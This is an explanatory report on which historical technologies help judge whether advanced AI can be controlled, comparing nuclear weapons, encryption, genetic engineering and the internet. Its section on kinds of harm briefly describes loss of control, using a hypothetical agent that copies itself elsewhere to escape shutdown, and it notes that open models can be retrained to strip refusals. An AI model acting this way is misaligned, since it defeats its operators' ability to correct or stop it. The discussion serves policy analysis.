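# Which past technologies help to judge whether advanced AI can be controlled?

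## What does it mean to control a technology?

People who debate whether anyone can control advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it to an earlier technology. They argue that because the two share certain features, AI will behave like that technology or governments should regulate it in the same way. The usual comparisons are to nuclear weapons, encryption software, genetic engineering, electricity, the internet and aircraft, though some people hold that no earlier technology comes close. Each comparison implies a forecast of how much harm AI will do and how far anyone can limit it. Most also suggest existing rules that could be applied to AI, since governments have already had to decide what to do about the earlier technology.

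Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares AI to nuclear weapons. Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026 he likened Washington's decision to let the chipmaker Nvidia make AI chips for China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Fox News' *Anthropic CEO likens AI fight with China to Cold War* (2026) reports that in September he compared the AI race with China to the Cold War and asked for talks like those on arms limitation. His policies fit the comparison. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to keep restricting chip exports while it seeks coordination with China on safety, and he wants legislation that slows the most advanced AI work.

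Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, rejects Amodei's nuclear comparison. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put it to him in an April 2026 interview, Huang called it "lunacy". Patel then offered a milder version, comparing chips to enriched uranium, which has good uses but which nobody ships to a rival. Huang called that a lousy analogy too. He said that China can make its own chips and that the same logic would apply to microprocessors or electricity. He wants to sell American chips abroad so that the world's AI runs on American technology. Shilov (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world* that by September Huang was putting the chance that AI destroys the world by 2030 at zero, rejecting new regulations and urging the industry to go as fast as it can.

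Each comparison suits the company whose chief executive makes it, because Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that would buy them. Both arguments should therefore be checked, though the companies' interests are a poor reason to dismiss either.

The two men are also closer than their comparisons suggest. Amodei calls a pause in AI development both infeasible and undesirable. Huang told a summit in September that the industry should hold back whatever is not ready (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia CEO draws line on AI safety after alarming incidents*). A few weeks earlier, he had said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). In written testimony to the US Senate in December, he called compliance with export rules essential to national security (Huang, 2026, *Statement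 of Jensen Huang*). So neither wants to stop building AI or to release systems that nobody can manage. Their sharpest disagreement is over who should get the chips. The word "control" covers that question and several others, and it helps to separate them.

### Four kinds of control

- Control over development is the ability to decide whether, when and how fast anyone builds a technology. After Scottish scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, dozens of countries outlawed the cloning of human beings, and there is still no confirmed case of a cloned child.
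- Control over spread is the ability to limit who obtains a technology once it exists. Eight decades after the first atomic bomb, nine states have nuclear weapons.
- Control over use is the ability to prevent or punish harmful uses by people who already have the technology. Germany made thousands of tonnes of nerve agent during the Second World War and never used it in battle, a restraint that historians usually put down partly to fear of retaliation in kind.
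- Operating control is the ability of those who run a system to make it do what they intend and to stop it. The operators of a nuclear reactor can push neutron-absorbing rods into the core and end the chain reaction within seconds.

A technology can be under control in one of these senses and out of control in another. Sarin, a nerve agent that German chemists discovered in 1938, is an example. Nearly every government has joined a treaty that bans chemical weapons, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Some governments have used sarin, including Iraq's in the 1980s and Syria's in the 2010s, but most armies that could have used it have not. Governments have been much less able to control who makes it. In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect with some trained chemists, made its own sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a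 dozen people. Treaties and deterrence work on governments, but they did not stop the sect, and the authorities could only punish its members afterwards.

Two people may therefore disagree about whether chemical weapons show that control works, even though both have the history right. The same is true of most technologies that people compare with AI.

### What there is to control in AI

A modern AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. To train the model, developers run it on enormous quantities of text, images and other data while a program repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line or can simply work it out by reading the weights. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) groups AI with nuclear technology as a source of risk, partly because of this opacity.

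AI models need compute, meaning specialised chips and processing time, both for the training that produces them and for running them afterwards. Training a leading model occupies a great many chips for weeks or months. Answering one question takes very little compute by comparison, but a developer with millions of users, or an attacker who wants many copies working at once, also needs a lot of chips. Patel argued to Huang that a million copies of an AI hacker are far more dangerous than a thousand.

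Chips are physical objects that a few companies make, so a government can count them and stop them at a border. That makes compute the obvious thing to restrict for anyone who wants to control the spread of AI or its development in a rival country. Huang and Patel spent most of their time on whether such restrictions can work. Patel cited estimates that China could produce about a tenth of the computing power available to the United States, and argued that each additional chip helps to train a better model or run more copies of it. Huang replied that China has abundant energy, can combine larger numbers of older chips, and has already passed whatever threshold people worry about.

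Even if Huang is right about the threshold, his reply doesn't answer Patel's argument about quantity, because a country past the threshold can still do more with more chips. Huang's line about electricity does show that "this input could help to make a weapon" is too broad a reason for an embargo, since it would cover almost everything. But a scarce input that the buyer cannot easily replace is a better target than electricity, and Huang himself said that Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips because they are better.

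The weights are much harder to control because they are a file that anyone who has it can copy. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and sell access, which lets them refuse a customer, watch for abuse or withdraw the model. Others publish an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The developer cannot then recall it, and a user with modest skill can retrain it to remove its refusals. Makrehchi contrasts AI models, which spread cheaply once the weights are public, with fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure. Huang still defends open models, arguing that researchers need them to examine AI and build defences against it.

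Controlling a file is different from controlling a capability, as a case from April 2026 shows. Anthropic had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software, including one that had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The company withheld the model from the public and gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software first. It could do this because it held the file containing the model's weights. When Patel raised the case, Huang replied that Anthropic had trained the model on a "fairly mundane" amount of compute, of a type abundantly available in China. If he is right, Anthropic could control who used its own copy but not whether someone else built an equivalent. Restricting access gave those organisations time for repairs, which is useful but falls well short of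 non-proliferation, the policy of keeping a dangerous technology from spreading to more states or groups.

Many AI systems now work as agents. An agent receives a goal and some tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run commands on a computer, and takes many steps without a person approving each one. Its bad decisions therefore take effect directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has no effect until someone follows it. Huang told Patel that it would be "kind of insane" to let an agent run with nobody watching, and predicted that thousands of other agents would surround each capable one to keep it safe. That may happen, but the plan assumes that people have operating control over the watching agents, and whether people can control agents is still in question.

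Two more terms explain why such different comparisons both sound reasonable. AI is dual-use, meaning that it has both peaceful and harmful applications. Makrehchi's example is a model that assists in drug design but may also help someone design a new pathogen. AI is also a general-purpose technology, one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions, as the steam engine and electricity did. People who have dual use in mind tend to think of uranium, while those impressed by the breadth of applications think of the power grid. In one sentence of *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) used both kinds of comparison, saying he expected AI to reshape policy as nuclear weapons reshaped geopolitics and as the industrial revolution reshaped economic and social life.

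### Three kinds of harm

The kind of control that would help depends on how the harm comes about.

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally uses the system to cause, for example by having it write code to attack a hospital's network. The system is doing what its user wants, so the user's operating control offers no protection. Protection comes from control over use (monitoring, refusals built into the model, criminal law) and control over spread, which keeps the system away from people who would ignore the controls over use. Publishing the model's weights weakens both, because anyone can then copy the model and the developer can no longer monitor how it is used.

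An accident is harm that nobody intended and that the system was not working towards. For example, an agent told to delete old files might delete patient records because it misread a date. Operating control addresses accidents through testing before release, limits on what the agent can access, a person who can notice problems, a way to stop the agent, and a backup. Keeping the system away from rivals or criminals does little to prevent accidents, since careful and well-meaning operators have them too.

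The remaining kind, usually called loss of control, is a system acting against its operators' intentions. The model pursues an aim that nobody chose but that its training produced, and it may work around attempts to correct it. In a simple hypothetical case, an agent copies itself to another computer because a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task. Operating control is again the answer, but it is harder to achieve than for accidents because the safeguards have to withstand a system that is searching for ways past them. If developers can't provide that control, the fallback is control over development, which means building such systems later, more slowly or never.

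Amodei's November essay gives misuse and loss of control separate causes. He writes that whether someone can misuse a model depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test those safeguards. Loss of control depends on how carefully they train the model, how well they can see what happens inside it, and whether they are willing, or obliged, to hold it back. One of his five principles for legislation is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. A ban on chip exports would not replace this control over development, because the system that escapes its operators' control could just as well be American.

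Measures against one harm can make another worse. Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers look for faults, which should help prevent accidents and perhaps loss of control, but it also gives the model to anyone who wants to misuse it. A past technology that is a good comparison for one of these harms may be of very little use for judging the others.

### The choice of comparison

*AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 analogies for AI and sorts them into five groups: what AI is (a brain, an alien, a black box), how it works (an optimisation process, autocomplete on steroids), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a slave), what it is for (an adviser, a judge, a weapon) and its side effects (a pollutant, a driver of catastrophic risk). Only a handful name an earlier technology. Nuclear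 weapons and electricity are in the same group, so the argument between Amodei and Huang covers a small part of the list.

How much the choice of metaphor matters seems to depend on the audience. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Most readers in both groups favoured law and order, but the majority was smaller in the "virus" group, which put more weight on measures resembling public health. A metaphor therefore seems to shift public opinion only slightly.

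The choice of metaphor can have a greater effect in government and the courts. According to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, the US military's early talk of "cyberspace" helped to justify a new military command by putting the internet alongside land, sea, air and space as a domain of conflict. The same article describes an unsettled question in American law, which is whether judges should treat a chatbot as a kind of search engine or as a provider of content. Its maker will probably escape liability for what it writes in the first case, but can be liable in the second. Calling AI a "product" also has a drawback, since product-safety rules tend to miss risks that arise during development, before there is anything to sell.

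Specialists are criticising the nuclear comparison in particular. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that it is misdirecting AI policy. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, think that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. Makrehchi uses several comparisons at once. From the nuclear one he derives audits, incident reporting and export controls, and from the Industrial Revolution he derives retraining, wage insurance and competition policy. The history of computing leads him to expect that a few firms will dominate production while use spreads widely. These lists are largely compatible, which favours the method, but it gives no way to choose between them when they conflict, as they do over chip exports. That choice depends on whether AI shares the features that produced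 the historical outcome or only other features.

The table sets out the main comparisons. The pairings are rough, and people have used several of these histories to argue for opposite policies.

| Comparison | Kind of control mostly at issue | Regulation it is used to support |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Spread | Export controls on chips, inspections, arms-limitation talks |
| Encryption software | Spread | Freedom to publish code and weights, with the law aimed at harmful acts |
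| Genetic engineering | Development | A moratorium (a temporary halt) called by scientists, then safety rules graded by risk |
| Electricity | Use | Wide sale of the technology, with separate rules for each application |
| The internet | Use | Light regulation at first, and rules on which companies are liable for what |
| Aircraft, medicines and reactors | Operating control | Licences, testing before release, investigation of accidents |
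| No earlier technology | Development and operating control | Limits on building more capable systems until developers can show they control them |

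## When does a lesson from one technology carry over to another?

Nearly all arguments from past technologies to AI have the same form. An earlier technology had certain features and a certain outcome, and AI has the same features, so it will probably have the same outcome. For example, one person can argue that nuclear weapons spread slowly because they were dangerous and hard to build. The most capable AI is also dangerous and hard to build, so it should spread slowly if governments make a similar effort to limit it. Someone else can argue that export rules failed to contain encryption software, which was easy to copy, so they will also fail to contain AI models, which are easy to copy.

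Both arguments start from fairly accurate history but reach opposite conclusions, so accurate history isn't enough. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys attempts to say what else such an argument needs.

### Which shared features count

The simplest proposal is to count similarities. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1843 that every resemblance makes the conclusion a little more probable, unless we know it to be irrelevant. But we often don't know whether a resemblance is relevant. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Reid could not say whether moons have anything to do with life, so it is unclear what they add to his case.

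A feature that two cases share can even make the conclusion less likely. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was. But cold hinders life, so the Antarctic lakes give no reason to think life is more likely on Mars today than it was then.

The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions in 1966, two of which matter here. Her causal condition requires the shared features to be causally connected to the outcome in the earlier case. Her condition of no essential difference rules out an analogy if the new case is known to lack something on which the outcome depended. Physicists once made good use of an analogy between heat and a flowing fluid. When they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved, the analogy no longer met Hesse's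 standard, however many other similarities remained.

Hesse's causal condition is probably too strict for science. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, such as its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted electricity in the laboratory, so he predicted that it would also attract lightning. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the thirteenth. But his prediction could be tested, and he wrote "Let the experiment be made". A government deciding whether to restrict AI usually has no easy way to test a comparison by experiment, which is a reason to hold comparisons in AI policy to a standard closer to Hesse's than to Franklin's.

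Bartha keeps the core of Hesse's idea in two tests. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection in the earlier case between the shared features and the outcome. This connection can be a causal link, a mathematical proof or some other dependable relationship. The second, potential for generalisation, requires that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference that would break it. Which differences are critical depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw.

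Courts reason in this way, and three British cases show how little overall resemblance can matter. In 1932 the House of Lords ruled that a drinks manufacturer owed a duty of care to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it, because the harm was foreseeable and she had no chance to inspect the contents. In 1941 a court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repairs had caused a lift to collapse. Another court had earlier refused to apply it to an accident with a defective crane, because the injured workman had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A lift looks much more like a crane than like a bottle of ginger beer, but the opportunity to inspect mattered more than the resemblance.

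Whether a lesson carries over also depends on how strong a conclusion someone wants to draw from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes analogies that make an idea worth investigating from those that make it probable. In a review of Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran observes that analogies are much weaker than deductive or statistical arguments, and that people typically use them when they don't yet understand a subject well enough for anything better. This is roughly the situation with advanced AI.

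*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 studies, uses a similar distinction to defend the nuclear comparison. Researchers use the comparison for several purposes, so a list of dissimilarities doesn't refute every use. This is a good defence of using nuclear history to find questions, such as how inspectors might verify a treaty on AI, but a poor defence of a forecast that AI will spread slowly, because one important dissimilarity may be enough to undermine that forecast.

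### Nuclear weapons as a worked example

Suppose someone argues that governments can keep AI from spreading because they have kept nuclear weapons from spreading. To apply Bartha's first test, we need to identify what made nuclear weapons spread slowly. A large part of the usual explanation is that a bomb needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. These materials are scarce because making them takes large, expensive plants that inspectors and intelligence agencies have a good chance of detecting.

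Controls on nuclear information were less effective than controls on nuclear material. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, points out that the United States tried to keep both to itself after the Second World War, but the Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949. Once a secret got out, nobody could take it back, and a determined country could rediscover it without spying. Non-proliferation therefore came to focus on fissile material, weapons tests and delivery systems such as missiles, which people can monitor.

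The second test is whether AI has something that works like fissile material. Specialised chips may play that role in training a leading model, but nothing does in copying a finished one, since the weights are only a file. The nuclear lesson may therefore hold for training but not for copying, so it is too simple to say that AI as a whole is or isn't like nuclear weapons.

In one respect, copying an AI model is worse than the spread of nuclear secrets. A thief who steals a model's weights can run the model on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it, whereas someone with a stolen bomb design still has to find the uranium.

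The first test also has a problem. Vermeer notes that dozens of countries have been able to build or acquire nuclear weapons, but only ten have done so, and one of those, South Africa, later dismantled them. Scarcity cannot explain why a country that could make the material chose not to. Treaties, alliances and fear of the consequences must have helped to hold countries back. If these were the main reasons, controlling chips will reproduce only part of what kept nuclear weapons rare, and the rest will depend on whether governments are willing to go without the most capable AI. A country could give up the bomb and keep its power stations, but it is less clear that it could give up the dangerous uses of advanced AI and keep the profitable ones, since the same model may serve for both.

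### RAND's comparison of four technologies

Vermeer, of the American research organisation RAND, compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. He chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments had handled them, and also because they differ a good deal. His table scores each on four features. It has no row for AI, so this report adds the last row, based on his written comparisons and the state of AI in 2026.

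| Technology | Security or safety risks | Dual use | High barriers to competing in development | Controllable physical assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Decreasing over time | Yes |
| Encryption products | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AI in 2026 | Yes, but people dispute how large | Yes | Yes for training a leading model; no for running or adapting an open-weight one | Yes for chips; no for weights and code |

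Several of the original entries depend on dates and definitions. The "No" for risks from the internet fits its early years, when hardly anyone foresaw attacks on power grids or hospitals. The "No" for dual use in genetic engineering describes policy around 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms. Vermeer deliberately leaves out synthetic biology and biological weapons. Including them would change the entry to "Yes" and make genetic engineering look more like AI.

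In the row for AI, dual use is the least controversial entry. The entry for risk is not very controversial either, if it only records whether a risk exists. Even Jensen Huang wants companies to hold back systems that aren't ready. The dispute is about how large the risk is. Vermeer wrote in 2024 that AI catastrophe scenarios lacked the detail and rigour of nuclear war scenarios. The software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found have since made the risk of cyberattacks much more concrete, but they did less to settle whether an AI system might escape its operators' control.

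People also disagree about the barriers to development. Vermeer lists an extremely high threshold of technology and expertise among the similarities between AI and nuclear weapons. Huang's claim that China has enough compute to train a model like Mythos implies a threshold that keeps out most companies but not a large country. Chips are clearly physical assets, but people disagree about how much a government achieves by controlling them.

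The table has a more basic weakness, which follows from Hesse's causal condition. Vermeer says he picked these features because each appears in one or more of the four cases. He does not say that they produced the outcomes. He explains the outcomes in the text, where he emphasises whether people agreed on norms for the technology, whether there was something physical to control, and whether governments and private organisations worked together.

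Four cases are too few to show whether the difference in the last column explains why control succeeded or failed. Encryption is Vermeer's example of failure, and it is the only technology in his table without controllable physical assets. But he blames the failure at least as much on the collapse of an early consensus between the American government, universities and companies. Genetic engineering does have controllable physical assets, yet control also failed there in 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited.

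### Three scenarios and a missing one

Because AI could develop in different ways, Vermeer sets out three scenarios and suggests a model of regulation for each.

In Vermeer's first scenario, AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that someone can monitor. Nuclear regulation is then the closest model, and an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities and promotes peaceful uses, might help. Vermeer adds that such a body would have to assure other countries that they could enjoy the benefits of AI without building their own research infrastructure. Even rival countries would also have to agree that the risks were real, and he doubts they would if the risks were speculative or ambiguous.

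In the second, AI poses minimal risks, and the early internet is the model. Governments fund promising research that companies neglect, step in on matters such as privacy and biased decisions, and otherwise leave the rules to private bodies that set technical standards by consensus. This works only if the industry can form such bodies. He notes that people who favour openness for AI would have to explain how it deals with the larger risks and with competitors who don't share the internet's culture of openness.

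In the third scenario, AI poses substantial risks and there are few barriers to developing it. Vermeer is wary of strict government controls in this case because of the history of encryption. If people can build dangerous models on ordinary computers, there may be no physical asset worth controlling, and aggressive restrictions could harm the economy without improving security. He prefers the approach taken with genetic engineering, in which trusted scientific bodies help researchers agree on rules. In the United States, these could be the National Academies or the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and an international body could resemble the World Health Organization. He acknowledges that researchers may never agree, especially when the dispute is about ethics as well as safety.

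AI in 2026 does not fit any one of these scenarios very well. Many everyday uses belong in the second, while training the most capable models looks like the first. But the first scenario assumes that a technology that is hard to develop is also hard to acquire, and a model's weights are easy to copy once it exists. None of the scenarios covers a technology that poses serious risks and is hard to develop but can spread at almost no cost. Nuclear-style controls might work in that case until someone publishes or steals the weights, after which regulators would face something like the third scenario.

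Vermeer accepts this in part, saying that different kinds of AI may need different models of regulation, provided that research and development can be separated along those lines. That separation may not last. Developers can lower the cost of matching last year's best model, so a system that only a few companies could build may later be within reach of many. Rules designed for one scenario would need to allow for the move to another.

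### Acting before the effects are known

Regulation is also hard to time, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is relatively easy to change, but nobody knows its effects well enough to say what to change. By the time the effects are clear, people have built businesses, habits and other technologies around it, so changing it is slow and expensive.

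Vermeer gives the example of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. A different initial design might have made it harder for authoritarian governments to censor the internet, but few people were thinking about censorship when the design would have been easy to change. He does not conclude that governments should have kept tighter control, since another design would have had its own drawbacks.

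The dilemma helps to explain why historical comparisons are so popular, since they seem to show a new technology's effects before anyone has observed them. But the comparisons are least reliable early on, when people most want them, because that is also when people know least about whether the new technology has the features that mattered in the old one.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct and making sure that mistakes come to light quickly. A decision to keep a model's weights private is easy to reverse, but a decision to publish them is not. This is a good reason to wait when the risks are unclear, though not a decisive one, because waiting also has drawbacks, such as less outside scrutiny.

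AI may be a milder case of the dilemma than the internet in two ways. As Vermeer observes, people worried about AI's dangers from the beginning, so regulators aren't starting from complete ignorance. Developers also train new models often and can change how they train the next one. Things outside the laboratory are harder to change, such as an economy that depends on AI agents or an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

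### How comparisons mislead

People often make the mistake of choosing a comparison to fit a conclusion they have already reached. For example, people who think AI is dangerous sometimes compare training it to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but can still maul someone as an adult. Critics ask why they chose a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever, which people also raise and train, usually with good results. The chimpanzee example shows that a friendly upbringing might not produce a friendly adult. It gives no reason to think that AI will probably turn out this way, because the speaker could have picked a different animal.

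Lawyers openly choose comparisons that favor their side. The Institute for Law & AI describes lawsuits in which artists accuse the makers of image generators of infringing copyright. The artists call the generators sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of their training images. Their opponents compare the model to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, and under that comparison, training would be lawful. In this case there is a way to choose between the two, because experts can examine whether the models store copies, as the collage comparison assumes.

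Some critics conclude that people should mostly stop using analogies to argue about AI and discuss how it works instead. They make an exception for comparisons that estimate how often something happens, as long as whoever makes them looks for all the relevant cases and not just the convenient ones. Defenders reply that nobody can inspect an AI system that doesn't exist yet, and that people who extrapolate from today's models, supposedly directly, also assume that the future will resemble the past. They suggest presenting a rival comparison alongside one's own and explaining why the rival is worse. The defenders are right that some reliance on past cases is unavoidable, but the critics' demand is useful because explaining how the AI works lets opponents see exactly what to dispute.

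A single case cannot show how much each of its conditions contributed to the outcome. In the decades after 1945, fissile material was scarce, two superpowers dominated, alliances were strong and the public had seen pictures of Hiroshima. Because all of these conditions were present together, separating their effects requires other cases in which some were present and others absent. The choice of period within one history can also matter. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* finds that early studies often dealt with military AI, while more recent ones tend to draw on later nuclear regulation and arms control treaties. The review suggests that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can study it.

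People also tend to remember famous outcomes. According to the Institute for Law & AI, analogies with asbestos and genetically modified crops strongly influenced early debates about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. Both are well known because they caused harm or controversy. Hardly anyone would mention a new material that industry adopted without incident, but any estimate of how often new materials turn out to be dangerous should include such cases.

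Failed predictions also need care, because a warning that prompts people to prevent the danger will look mistaken afterwards. In the 1960s President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Such fears led governments to negotiate the non-proliferation treaty of 1968, which may be one reason why the prediction failed. That possibility makes the failed prediction a weaker reason to doubt warnings about AI.

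In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong found several of these faults in how American officials used history when they decided to send large numbers of troops to Vietnam in 1965. The officials relied heavily on the Korean War, in which the United States had held off a communist attack on the South but had drawn China into the fighting by advancing too far north. George Ball, a senior State Department official, objected that South Korea had had a stable government and had faced an open invasion, neither of which was true of South Vietnam. He thought the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide, but he did not persuade his colleagues.

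Khong argues that people tend to pick analogies for their surface similarities and then hold on to them when contrary evidence appears. He also disputes the view that officials decide first and look for a historical justification later. In his account, officials used the same comparisons in private as in public, and the comparison with Korea helps to explain why President Johnson chose gradual escalation in Vietnam over harsher options that might have brought China into the war. If Khong is right, a bad comparison can help cause a bad decision. But his evidence comes from documents and interviews, which can't show what Johnson would have done if nobody had mentioned Korea. Experiments can address that kind of question, at least for ordinary readers.

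### Do comparisons change people's minds?

The best-known evidence comes from *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), in which 485 students each read one of two reports on crime in an invented city. The reports gave the same statistics and differed only in whether they called crime a "beast" or a "virus". In the "beast" group, 74% of the students' proposals for the city favoured enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% in the "virus" group. The rest favoured social reforms such as better schools. Only 15 students named the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them most.

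In a further experiment, the two versions differed by a single word, and the figures were 71% and 54%. In another, participants thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor. The difference vanished, so the word had to describe crime to have an effect. Putting the metaphor at the end of the report also removed its effect, at least on which information people chose to look up next. This suggests that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret what they read after it. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013), a later set of studies, found that the metaphor still mattered when people chose from a list of policies.

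Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) could not reproduce the result in the four experiments reported in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, one run in the Netherlands and three in the United States. They added a neutral version that called crime simply a "problem", and tested the report with and without other phrases that might support the metaphor, such as a city whose "defense systems have weakened". In two of the experiments, they also asked for people's views before they read the report. Reading about crime made people keener on enforcement whichever version they saw, and the metaphor made no detectable difference. The first three experiments had about 250 people each and could have missed a small effect. The fourth had 1,026 people, and their average scores were 1.05 for the beast version, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem, on a scale from 0 (two reform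 policies chosen) to 2 (two enforcement policies).

Thibodeau and Boroditsky, who ran the original research, replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They argued that people's view of one policy on the list, neighbourhood watch programmes, had changed. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people rated it at about 59 in 2011 but about 37 in 2014. When they counted it as reform, they found a metaphor effect in the data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment. They found the effect again in two new experiments with more than 500 people each.

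Reclassifying an answer after seeing the results is a weak way to defend a finding, and the earlier rating came from only 35 people. The second new experiment is more convincing because it left out the disputed policy and offered a plain choice between street patrols and education. Together, the studies suggest that a metaphor can shift opinion on crime, but that the effect is small and depends on details of the wording and the options. The 18-percentage-point gap in the first experiment is probably not a good guide to the effect's usual size.

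Evidence about AI itself is less direct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and analysed 11,790 answers from May 2023 to August 2024. The metaphors, together with how warm, competent and human-like they made AI sound, accounted for about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI. People who called AI a thief tended to trust it less. But participants chose their own metaphors, so they may well have called AI a thief because they already distrusted it.

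*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop at which 12 people, including business leaders and two former members of Congress, imagined good futures with AI and how society might reach them. The organisers gave them case studies on machines that displaced workers, on electricity and growth, and on the monopolies of the late nineteenth century. The organisers thought the history widened the participants' imagination and made the discussion more realistic. But no group did the exercise without the history, and the organisers recommend designing future workshops to measure the benefits of using history.

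Researchers could test this directly by giving everyone the same facts about AI and randomly assigning them to read a comparison with nuclear weapons, a comparison with electricity, or no comparison. Asking for their views on export controls or licences before and after the reading would show how much those views changed. Researchers could also tell some of those who read a comparison where it breaks down, to see whether they move back towards their earlier views.

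## Is AI like nuclear weapons?

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons are usually thinking about whether its spread can be controlled. Nuclear weapons spread after 1945, but far more slowly than many officials feared, partly because fissile material is scarce and partly because of what governments did.

### From one nuclear state to nine

The United States at first relied on secrecy, although some of its advisers thought secrecy would not work for long. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American research during the war, argued in 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. They were about right, since the first Soviet test came in August 1949, about four years after the first American test in July 1945.

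Spies helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, handed over much of its design, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the one the United States dropped on Nagasaki. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two, so better security would have delayed its bomb only briefly. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the nuclear policy specialist Ankit Panda writes that the scientists who built the first bomb already knew there was no single secret to keep, because physicists around the world increasingly understood the principles.

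American officials also tried to put the technology under international control while they still had a monopoly. In early 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and advisers under David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power agency, rejected a simple ban backed by inspections. In their report, quoted in HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*, they saw "no prospect for security against atomic warfare" in such a system. They wanted an international authority to control uranium supplies and do all the dangerous work itself. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, they thought a body concerned only with enforcement would know too little to recognise new threats. An AI inspectorate would have the same problem, since most of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them.

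Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's representative, presented an amended version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He had added penalties that no great power could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and rejected the plan. Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews a study by Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), which concludes that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Boudreaux and colleagues expect an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead to look equally unfair to its rivals.

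A fairer offer might also have failed. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* notes that Soviet diplomats had put atomic energy last on a long agenda for talks in December 1945, and that Stalin was already building his own bomb.

In March 1963, when there were four nuclear states, President Kennedy warned that there might be fifteen or twenty by 1975 (Gard, 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). At the end of 1975 there were seven, even counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb, and India, which had tested a device that it called peaceful. Pakistan and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons later.

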